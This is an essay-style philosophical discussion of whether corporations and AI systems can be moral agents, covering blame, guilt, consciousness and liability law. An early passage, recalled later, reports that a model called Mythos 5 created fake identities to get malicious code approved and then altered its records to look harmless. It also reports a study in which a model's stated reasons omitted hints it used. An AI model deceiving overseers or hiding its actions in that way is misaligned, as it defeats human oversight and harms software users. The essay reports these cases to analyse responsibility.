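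For example, a robot might offer to carry a stranger's heavy shopping. In Véliz's view, the stranger's aching arms only trigger an instruction in the robot. They are not a reason for it to help, since it has no desires and no idea what aching arms feel like. Similarly, the algorithms that find customers for American for-profit colleges look for people in the poorest postcodes who have clicked on payday loan advertisements. The algorithms can't evaluate whether this is decent.

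Véliz also wrote in 2021 that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons. That no longer describes the leading systems well. A language model can defend an answer, respond to an objection, revise what it said and explain what is wrong with targeting poor students. On the surface, this is most of what Pettit means by being conversable.

However, the reasons a model gives aren't always the ones that produced its answer. In a 2025 experiment, researchers at Anthropic put hints in test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint to reach its answer, it mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Fourie describes a more worrying case from the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Anthropic's Mythos 5. The model created fake identities and tried to trick a software maintainer into approving malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless.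 A system that does this can apparently anticipate how people will judge its conduct, but isn't restrained by this. But human fraudsters also hide the evidence, and we blame them more for it. One failure to respond to moral reasons doesn't show that a system lacks the capacity to do so, though Fourie thinks it unlikely that any AI system yet meets the threshold for moral agency.

Véliz can accept that machines argue well, since a moral zombie would argue as well as we do. The dispute is over premise 3. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that none of the capacities that moral agency seems to need requires experience. For example, someone can believe that Switzerland is a country, and pack a passport because of it, without there being anything it is like to have that belief. Someone can want a marker to write on a whiteboard without any particular feeling of wanting.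 Some moral concepts, such as equality, have no obvious connection with feeling either.

Pain is a harder case. People born unable to feel physical pain can still learn that it's wrong to burn someone, and why, but they have suffered in other ways, so they don't show that a being with no feelings could understand this. Such a being could know that burned people scream, that they would give up a great deal to make the pain stop, and that this counts heavily against burning them. Véliz would say that it still doesn't know what is bad about pain. Semler holds that moral understanding doesn't require consciousness. The zombie example can't decide between them, because it stipulates that the zombie behaves as we do. Anyone who concludes that the zombie doesn't understand must already think that understanding takes more than the right behaviour and internal organisation. Searle and the functionalists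 also disagree about whether it does.

### Guilt and the purpose of blame

Some critics of corporate moral agency focus on what a wrongdoer should feel afterwards. *The Moral Agency of Corporations and its Implications for Criminal Law Theory* (Rich 2016) discusses several of them. David Luban, Alan Strudler and David Wasserman argued that an entity without guilt or shame can't appreciate the significance of moral criticism. Michael McKenna argued that guilt and indignation involve distinctive feelings, and that corporations, though rational agents, are therefore not moral ones.

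Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess replied in 2017 that a corporation can have the features of guilt that moral agency requires. A person who feels guilty recognises having done wrong, accepts criticism for it, and is moved to make amends and do better. A company can do all of this through its own procedures. It might investigate an accident, admit fault, compensate the victims and change its safety rules because its policies commit it to acting rightly. A company that apologises only to protect its share price lacks the equivalent of guilt, just as a person who apologises only out of self-interest lacks guilt.

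French had defended a more extreme version of this idea. He thought when an employee apologises for charging a customer twice, the company's rules can turn this into corporate regret even if nobody there regrets anything. Rich finds this implausible. If a president apologised for a historical wrong and we learned that the president felt no remorse, we would think the apology was fake.

Rich proposes instead that corporations get real emotions from their members. If an employee making a sleazy beer advertisement says in a meeting that it disgusts her, and her colleagues discuss this, her disgust becomes part of the company's moral sense, even if they decide to run the advertisement. The company is not disgusted if she keeps the feeling private. Similarly, if a company's directors are saddened by the murder of a local student and set up a scholarship, their sadness becomes the company's.

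This explains how feelings can influence a corporate decision, but only the directors feel sad. So it doesn't satisfy anyone who thinks, like McKenna, that the moral agent itself must have the feeling. It also doesn't help with AI systems, which have no members whose emotions could influence their decisions. Functional guilt could extend to AI, since it requires only the right responses to wrongdoing. So could Rich's further argument that emotions distort moral judgement as often as they improve it. For example, sadness at one person's misery can make someone treat others unfairly, and guilt can make people avoid a situation they ought to put right.

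The two sides also assume different things about what blame is for. If its purpose is to make wrongdoers feel remorse, blaming something that can't feel is pointless. List and Pettit put more weight on how blame affects future conduct. They compare holding a group agent responsible to parents holding a teenager responsible, partly so that the teenager will become more responsible. Blame can serve this purpose if the entity can recognise a criticism and act on it, and List explicitly denies that responsibility requires consciousness. Ordinary blame seems to have both purposes. The families of people who died on the *Herald of Free Enterprise* could reasonably want the ferry company to admit its fault and change its procedures, which it can do. They could also want someone to feel terrible about what happened, and that would have to be a person.

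A different objection would apply even to an AI system that felt guilt. In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, Hakli and Mäkelä (2019) argue that robots could have every capacity that moral agency requires and still not be responsible, because of how they acquired those capacities. They draw on Alfred Mele's theory of autonomy, which he illustrates with two equally devoted philosophers. One developed her values over many years, while brainwashers gave the other hers overnight. The two philosophers now think alike, but on Mele's theory only the first is autonomous. In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä trace the robots' problem to their having been engineered. According to List, their 2019 paper also rejects the moral responsibility of collectives.

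The brainwashing example is an imperfect analogy because the victim already had values, which the brainwashers overrode. A new AI system has none to override, so in that respect it is more like a young child. But children gradually become able to question what their parents taught them, and most people would hesitate to hold them fully responsible before then. So the objection is strongest against a system that can't revise the values its developers gave it. If a system could examine those values and reject some of them, it would be harder to explain why its origin should matter more than a strict upbringing does.

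### Whether moral agents must matter for their own sake

An agent that can be responsible might seem to deserve moral consideration in return. List presents a dilemma. If moral status depends on an entity's capacities as an agent, then any company or AI system with the capacities of a human adult must have the same moral status as a human adult. If it doesn't, something else has to explain human beings' moral status. Species membership would be an arbitrary explanation, and it would exclude chimpanzees.

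List finds the first option hard to accept. He proposes that an entity can matter for its own sake only if it is conscious or has the potential to be, as babies and patients who may wake from a coma do, though he adds that this may not be sufficient. On this view, only a conscious entity can have non-derivative rights, meaning rights based on its own moral importance. An AI system without consciousness could still have derivative rights, perhaps even a right to free speech. Solum observed in 1992 that if AI speech gave people useful information, that benefit alone could justify such a right, whether or not the AI itself mattered morally.

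Some people argue against corporate moral agency from the link between agency and status. They say that if a corporation were a moral agent, it would have to be a moral person with the rights of one, and since it clearly isn't a moral person, it can't be a moral agent. In Hasnas's version, corporations that met Pettit's conditions for moral agency would also qualify for the right to vote. French accepted the first step of the argument in his early theory, and more recently Kenneth Silver has argued that corporations do have a certain moral status.

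List rejects the first step, because he thinks there can be moral agents that matter only derivatively. Babies show that there can be status without agency, but his view requires agency without status, and there is no uncontroversial example of that. Followers of Immanuel Kant will say there can't be one, since they think persons have dignity because they can act on moral principles.

The best support for List's view is that if an agent such as a company has no experiences, dissolving it may frustrate its plans but makes nothing worse from its point of view. This won't convince someone who thinks that a frustrated goal is bad for whoever has it, felt or not, but that person should probably accept that capable companies have some moral status. Anyone who agrees with Véliz that every moral agent can feel avoids this dilemma.

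List also seems to have shaped his criterion to fit the result he wanted. He says that it should include all human beings, make room for animals, and exclude group agents and current AI systems. Caulfield and Laufer objected to theories of agency that philosophers had shaped in this way. But there are reasons to use consciousness as the criterion that don't depend on any view about companies. It explains, for instance, why kicking a dog can wrong it but kicking a filing cabinet can't.

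### Whether corporations and computers lack consciousness

The criterion excludes companies and AI systems only if they are not conscious. List argued in 2021 that consciousness occurs only in systems that integrate information very tightly, with massive internal feedback like that in the mammalian cortex, and that no existing corporation or conventional computer does this. He relied mainly on the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, which equates consciousness with the degree to which a system as a whole affects its own states, beyond what its parts do separately.

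It is fairly safe to say that corporations are not conscious. Employees share information through meetings and emails, which carry very little compared with what passes between the parts of one employee's brain. Integrated information theory also implies that when one system contains another, only the more integrated of the two is conscious, so a company would have to be more integrated than its members to be conscious. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, however, has argued that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious, since it has most of the features that lead materialists to say that a rabbit is. List allows that a population of billions might conceivably be conscious if each person simulated one neuron of a brain, but no company resembles that.

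For AI, much more depends on which theory of consciousness is right. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to physical hardware. It implies that a language model running on ordinary chips is not conscious, however well it reasons, while the same program might be conscious on chips wired like a brain. List accepted that brain-like computers might one day be conscious. If the theory is right, two AI systems could give the same answers for the same reasons, yet only one would be a candidate for moral status.

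Other leading theories explain consciousness by function, so on these theories the type of chip doesn't matter. According to global workspace theory, for example, a mental state is conscious when the brain makes its content available to many specialised processes at once. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini argued in 2024 that, if this theory is correct, agents built on language models either are already conscious or could easily be made so.

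The evidence doesn't clearly favour either integrated information theory or global workspace theory. In 2025, the Cogitate Consortium, a large collaboration, published a test in which 256 people looked at images while researchers recorded their brain activity. The results contradicted important predictions of both theories. Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues recommend checking AI systems for indicators of consciousness drawn from several theories. In 2023 they found no strong candidate for consciousness among the systems of the time, but also no obvious technical barrier to building one.

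This makes List's premise harder to defend for AI than for corporations. He would have to show that consciousness depends on hardware, or that today's models also fail to meet the criteria of the functional theories. The models' skill in conversation can't settle this, because a system trained on human writing would learn to talk about feelings whether or not it had any.

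## Where the comparison between corporations and AI systems fails

Rönnegard rejects corporate moral agency but leaves the question open for machines in a footnote to his argument from autonomy. He thinks an agent must be aware of its own intentions, but he doesn't think this requires a biological brain. He can imagine a future AI with such awareness, whereas he says that a corporate structure isn't aware of anything and never will be. His objection therefore applies to AI systems only as long as they lack awareness.

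Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, argue that corporations are a poor guide to AI even if corporations are moral agents. They reply to several writers who cited the punishment of corporations to support punishing robots. One of these writers, Gabriel Hallevy, argued that if criminal law covers an abstract thing like a corporation, it would be unreasonable to exclude AI systems, which resemble humans more closely than corporations do.

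### What corporations consist of

Bhargava and Velasquez reply that a corporation consists of human agents and can act only through them. An AI system doesn't consist of agents and, once running, doesn't need anyone to act for it. Most of the usual arguments for and against holding corporations responsible concern the effects on their members, so those arguments don't apply to AI.

The comparison fails for deterrence, for example. Pettit argues that blaming a whole company gives its shareholders a reason to put checks on the board. An AI system has no shareholders or staff inside it who could respond this way. Its engineers might redesign it after criticism, but Bhargava and Velasquez think that criticising how a device works is different from holding the device responsible.

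The arguments against corporate responsibility also do not apply to AI systems, because an AI system has no human members who carry out its acts or whose interests could be harmed. A fine on a company can hurt cleaners who knew nothing about the crime, and blaming the company may let the guilty employees escape. Velasquez also feared that people who regard a corporation as a person would sacrifice its members' interests to it.

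Some of these arguments apply to AI better than Bhargava and Velasquez allow. They list consumers among the innocent people who suffer when a court punishes a company, and consumers aren't part of the company. Patients may suffer similarly if a regulator shuts down a hospital's diagnostic system. Developers can also try to blame their system. Bhargava and Velasquez treat the developers' responsibility for building it as a separate question, but a court may have to consider both questions after an accident.

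Critics illustrate the main difference between corporations and AI systems with a system that approves mortgages in a racist pattern because a racist programmer built it. If the programmer later gives up these beliefs, the system carries on as before. But if all the members of a racist group give up their racist beliefs, the group will change too, because they will start to remove its racist policies.

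Corporations, like AI systems, can keep discriminating after the people behind them have lost their prejudices. A bank's unprejudiced staff could still use an old credit formula that penalises certain neighbourhoods because nobody has checked what it does. The bank would change the formula only after someone noticed the problem, and a programmer who still had access to an automated mortgage system could correct the same fault there. The remaining difference is that the bank needs people to act for it every day, and any of them might notice the problem and refuse to go along with it, while a system that runs unattended lacks that safeguard.

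### A dilemma about corporate wrongdoing

Bhargava and Velasquez also have a more general argument, for which they grant that corporations have beliefs, intentions and even feelings. When a corporation seems to have done something wrong, there are two possibilities:

- **Some of the people who brought it about are morally responsible.** In that case, the corporation did what its members made it do, and it had no way to refuse. It is like someone whose brain an evil neuroscientist has altered so that they can't help committing a crime. We would excuse that person, so we should nearly always excuse the corporation.
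- **None of them is morally responsible.** It still doesn't follow that the corporation is. Suppose a mafia boss plans to kill a rival at a wedding. Before he can do it, the toddler in his arms fires a real gun, thinking it is a toy, and kills the rival. The child isn't to blame, and the boss wanted the rival dead, but the boss didn't murder him, because his intention didn't cause the shot. In the same way, a critic of a corporation has to show that its own attitudes brought about the harm, and in the right way.

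Neither problem arises for an AI system that acts by itself. Bhargava and Velasquez conclude that anyone who thinks AI systems can be responsible should argue for this directly, instead of first trying to show that corporations can be.

The comparison with the neuroscientist is doubtful. The neuroscientist interferes with a mind that would otherwise have worked differently, whereas a company can decide things only through its members. The company can also influence its members. If employees fake safety tests because the company's targets reward it, they are to blame, but it's odd to say they forced the company to fake the tests.

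The demand in the second case is fair, and defenders of corporate responsibility can try to meet it. For the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, they would have to show that the company's own procedures led the crew to sail with the bow doors open, not just that the company was careless and the ship sank.

Bhargava and Velasquez add that current theories don't allow for a corporation having an excuse. They challenge defenders to describe a group that has an excuse for a bad act when its members' attitudes don't fully account for what it did. A small change to Pettit's example of the three workers seems to provide such a case. Suppose the safety measure's manufacturer forged the test results, which misled two of the workers into believing that the measure is effective. Under the premise-centred procedure, the company buys equipment that none of the workers wanted, and it electrocutes a visitor. List's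 knowledge condition excuses the company if it had no reasonable way to discover the forgery.

The dilemma doesn't rule out corporate responsibility, but defenders have to explain how a company's attitudes work through its employees. Nobody has to explain this for a single AI system. The advice to argue about AI directly is sound even if the case against corporate responsibility fails.

### Members and makers

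List accepts that people constitute a group agent but only cause an AI system to exist and influence what it does. He thinks this difference helps his case, because it makes an AI system's agency harder to reduce to human agency than a company's is. A company's attitudes supervene on its members' attitudes, so List and Pettit needed formal results to answer the worry that the company's agency is just its members' agency. An AI system's attitudes don't supervene on anyone's, so this worry doesn't arise. Some systems might even evolve in an artificial environment without a human designer.

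Bhargava and Velasquez could agree with most of this, since they too think that AI avoids a problem that corporations have. Corporations still give List an example of a responsible agent that isn't a human being. The example is less useful if a company can respond to moral reasons only because its members can. List answers that it doesn't matter how an entity responds to reasons, and that an AI system would need a different mechanism. But then the evidence that AI systems have such a mechanism must come from studying them.

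Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, also compares artificial agents to victims of manipulation, but with the opposite result. For Bhargava and Velasquez, the corporation is like the neuroscientist's victim and the AI system isn't. For Courtenage, the machine is the victim:

1. People aren't responsible for an act if someone else secretly implanted the beliefs and desires that led to it.
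2. Designers give a machine its goals and its ways of choosing, to make sure that it serves their purposes.
3. A machine has no will that is independent of its design.
4. So a machine isn't responsible for what it does.

Founders design companies too, but a company's members have wills of their own. A board can adopt an environmental policy because its directors care about the environment, whatever the founders wanted. Courtenage thinks that manipulation excuses an agent only if it is total, so a company can be responsible despite its founders' influence. Making some of a machine's choices random doesn't free it from its designers' control, because they decided that it should choose this way. Letting it rewrite its own code doesn't help either, since it would judge each change by the standards it started with.

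This is similar to Hakli and Mäkelä's argument about engineered robots, except that it does not apply to collectives. The exception is awkward for defenders of corporate moral agency, because the freedom that is supposed to make the company responsible belongs to its members. A critic can therefore say that the members are responsible rather than the company.

Premise 2 also fits a facial recognition program better than a language model. Developers train a language model instead of writing out its goals, and they often get behaviour they didn't want. When Mythos 5 created fake identities to get malicious code approved, it presumably wasn't carrying out its developer's plan. Courtenage allows that a very general design might leave a machine free enough to be responsible, but doesn't say how general. Unwanted behaviour isn't enough to show that a system is free, because a system doesn't choose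 the values it acquires by accident in training any more than it chooses the ones its developers intended.

### How people assign blame

People outside philosophy may not notice these distinctions. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) compared how people blame humans, companies and AI. The analysis covered 513 people in the United States, who each read one of 12 versions of a story in which "Jarvis" manages potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis is an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot with artificial intelligence, and either knows about the pollution or doesn't. Either many local people become ill, or heavy rain dilutes the fertiliser and nobody does. Participants rated how wrong the action was and how much blame Jarvis deserved, on scales from 1 to 7.

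Blame depended most on whether Jarvis knew about the pollution. Knowledge accounted for about 22% of the variation in blame that the other factors left unexplained, and the type of agent for only about 4%. People blamed the company about as much as the human employee. They were also as willing to say that the robot "knew" about the pollution as to say it of the company or the employee, even when they could choose the more cautious phrase "had information".

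In the versions where people became ill, participants blamed the robot less than the employee or the company. If the robot knew about the pollution, they even blamed it less when people became ill than when nobody did, though this difference was barely statistically significant. Stuart and Kneer suspect that when there is real harm, people look for a human being who is responsible. That would fit Bhargava and Velasquez's distinction, since a company has people in it and a robot doesn't.

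This is an early result from a single story, and it predates today's AI agents. It is also evidence about how people assign blame, which doesn't settle who deserves it. Stuart and Kneer suggested a further experiment comparing groups of humans, groups of AI systems and mixed groups.

### AI teams and AI-run companies

Developers already run AI agents in teams. If each AI agent in a team is an intentional agent, the team consists of agents, contrary to what Bhargava and Velasquez say about AI. But the team itself may not be a group agent. List doesn't count workers on strike as a group agent, and AI agents that each do part of a task may be no different. Pettit's argument also requires a group to have a lasting purpose, which a team that exists only for a single task lacks.

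A permanent team of AI agents might qualify as a group agent. Three AI agents with different information could vote on Pettit's three questions in the same pattern as the workers, and the team could adopt a decision that none of them favoured. Bhargava and Velasquez's dilemma would apply to this team as it does to a company. If one of the AI agents were morally responsible for a harm, they would excuse the team. If none were, holding the team responsible would require tracing the harm to the team's own attitudes. So theories of corporate responsibility may be more useful for AI teams than for single AI systems.

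Penalties would still work differently for AI systems than for corporations. If the agents are copies of one model, a developer who retrains the model because one copy misbehaved will change how future copies behave, including those doing different work. This resembles collective punishment, though it wrongs the other copies only if they matter morally for their own sake.

AI systems might also join human organisations. The questions at a 2025 workshop in Oxford, the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, included whether AI systems could be members of group agents and how this would affect a group's responsibility. In the extreme case, AI systems would do all of a company's work and make all its decisions. Bhargava and Velasquez wrote in 2019 that nobody on either side of the debate denied that corporations need people in order to act, but a company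 run entirely by AI would not need them.

| | Corporation with human staff | Single AI system | AI-run company |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it consists of | People who follow shared rules | Software and hardware, with no agents as parts | AI agents, perhaps with a few people |
| Dependence on human action | Constant, since it acts only through people | People build and start it, but it may then act alone | Small from day to day, though owners may set its goals or close it |
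| Who bears a penalty | Shareholders, staff and customers | Its owner and users, unless it has assets of its own | Its owners and customers, but few or no staff |
| What counts as one agent | The organisation, as its rules define it | The model, or each running copy | The company, each AI agent in it, or both |

Courtenage's defence of corporate responsibility wouldn't cover an AI-run company, because no human members would bring in values from outside its design. A functionalist would have no reason to treat such a company differently from an ordinary one that reached its decisions in the same way. On Rönnegard's view, an AI manager might be responsible if it were aware of its intentions, but the company still wouldn't be.

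### Company law as a model for AI

List wants regulators to license autonomous AI for high-stakes uses only if the system, or a legal representative, is fit to be held responsible for what it does. He proposes a similar condition for powerful companies. A licence could require assets or insurance to compensate victims. If a system can't be a moral agent, its owner or operator could be strictly liable for any harm it does. They would have to pay even if they weren't at fault, and couldn't avoid liability by blaming the algorithm.

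*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List in the same journal, objects to both options. A rule that AI must be a moral agent could keep a medical system off the market even if it made better diagnoses than doctors. Regulators could instead test such systems and withdraw any that became dangerous. Strict liability would put the whole cost on people who, by List's own account, aren't fully responsible. In a company, some people have agreed to take on legal responsibility, but nobody has an equivalent role for AI. If the company that developed the system accepts that responsibility, this is ordinary corporate liability, and AI needs no special norm. For medical AI, a no-fault insurance scheme could compensate injured patients without holding anyone liable.

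The complaint about unfairness is weak when a firm chooses to sell an AI system for profit and can insure itself. Employers already pay for their employees' carelessness without being at fault. The objection that AI needs no special norm is stronger, but it may not weaken List's proposal much, since he compares the proposal to strict liability in the food industry. No-fault insurance would compensate victims, but it would give developers little reason to make their systems safer unless riskier systems cost more to insure.

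Another option is to make AI systems legal persons, as corporations are. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, argues that most legal systems could do this but that none should for now. This legal possibility proves little about AI, since temples in India and a river in New Zealand are legal persons too. Bhargava and Velasquez make a similar point about criminal responsibility, which the law once attributed to pigs, rats and grasshoppers.

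Chesterman thinks corporate personhood is a poor model for AI systems. A corporation's decisions trace back to human agents and shareholders, but even the people who built an AI system may not understand why it acted. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could say the car should pay for its own crashes, although the car might own nothing. Solum considered the corporate precedent in 1992. According to *Tool or Colleague?*, an essay against AI personhood, he rejected the analogy because corporations still seemed to need the rights and property of human beings.

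Pettit would deny that every corporate decision traces back to a person who favoured it, but for legal purposes it may be enough to find out who owns and runs the company. That would be harder if an AI system ran it. Chesterman suggests that lawmakers could create corporate structures for AI systems if necessary, with any limits on liability subject to the usual rules. But someone could then set up a company with very little money, leave an AI system to run it, and rely on limited liability when it caused harm. Courts can set limited liability aside when people use a company to commit fraud or injustice, but an owner who simply left the system alone might have done neither. Chesterman also proposes strict duties of oversight and financial security for potential harms, and lawmakers could impose both on whoever sets up such a company.
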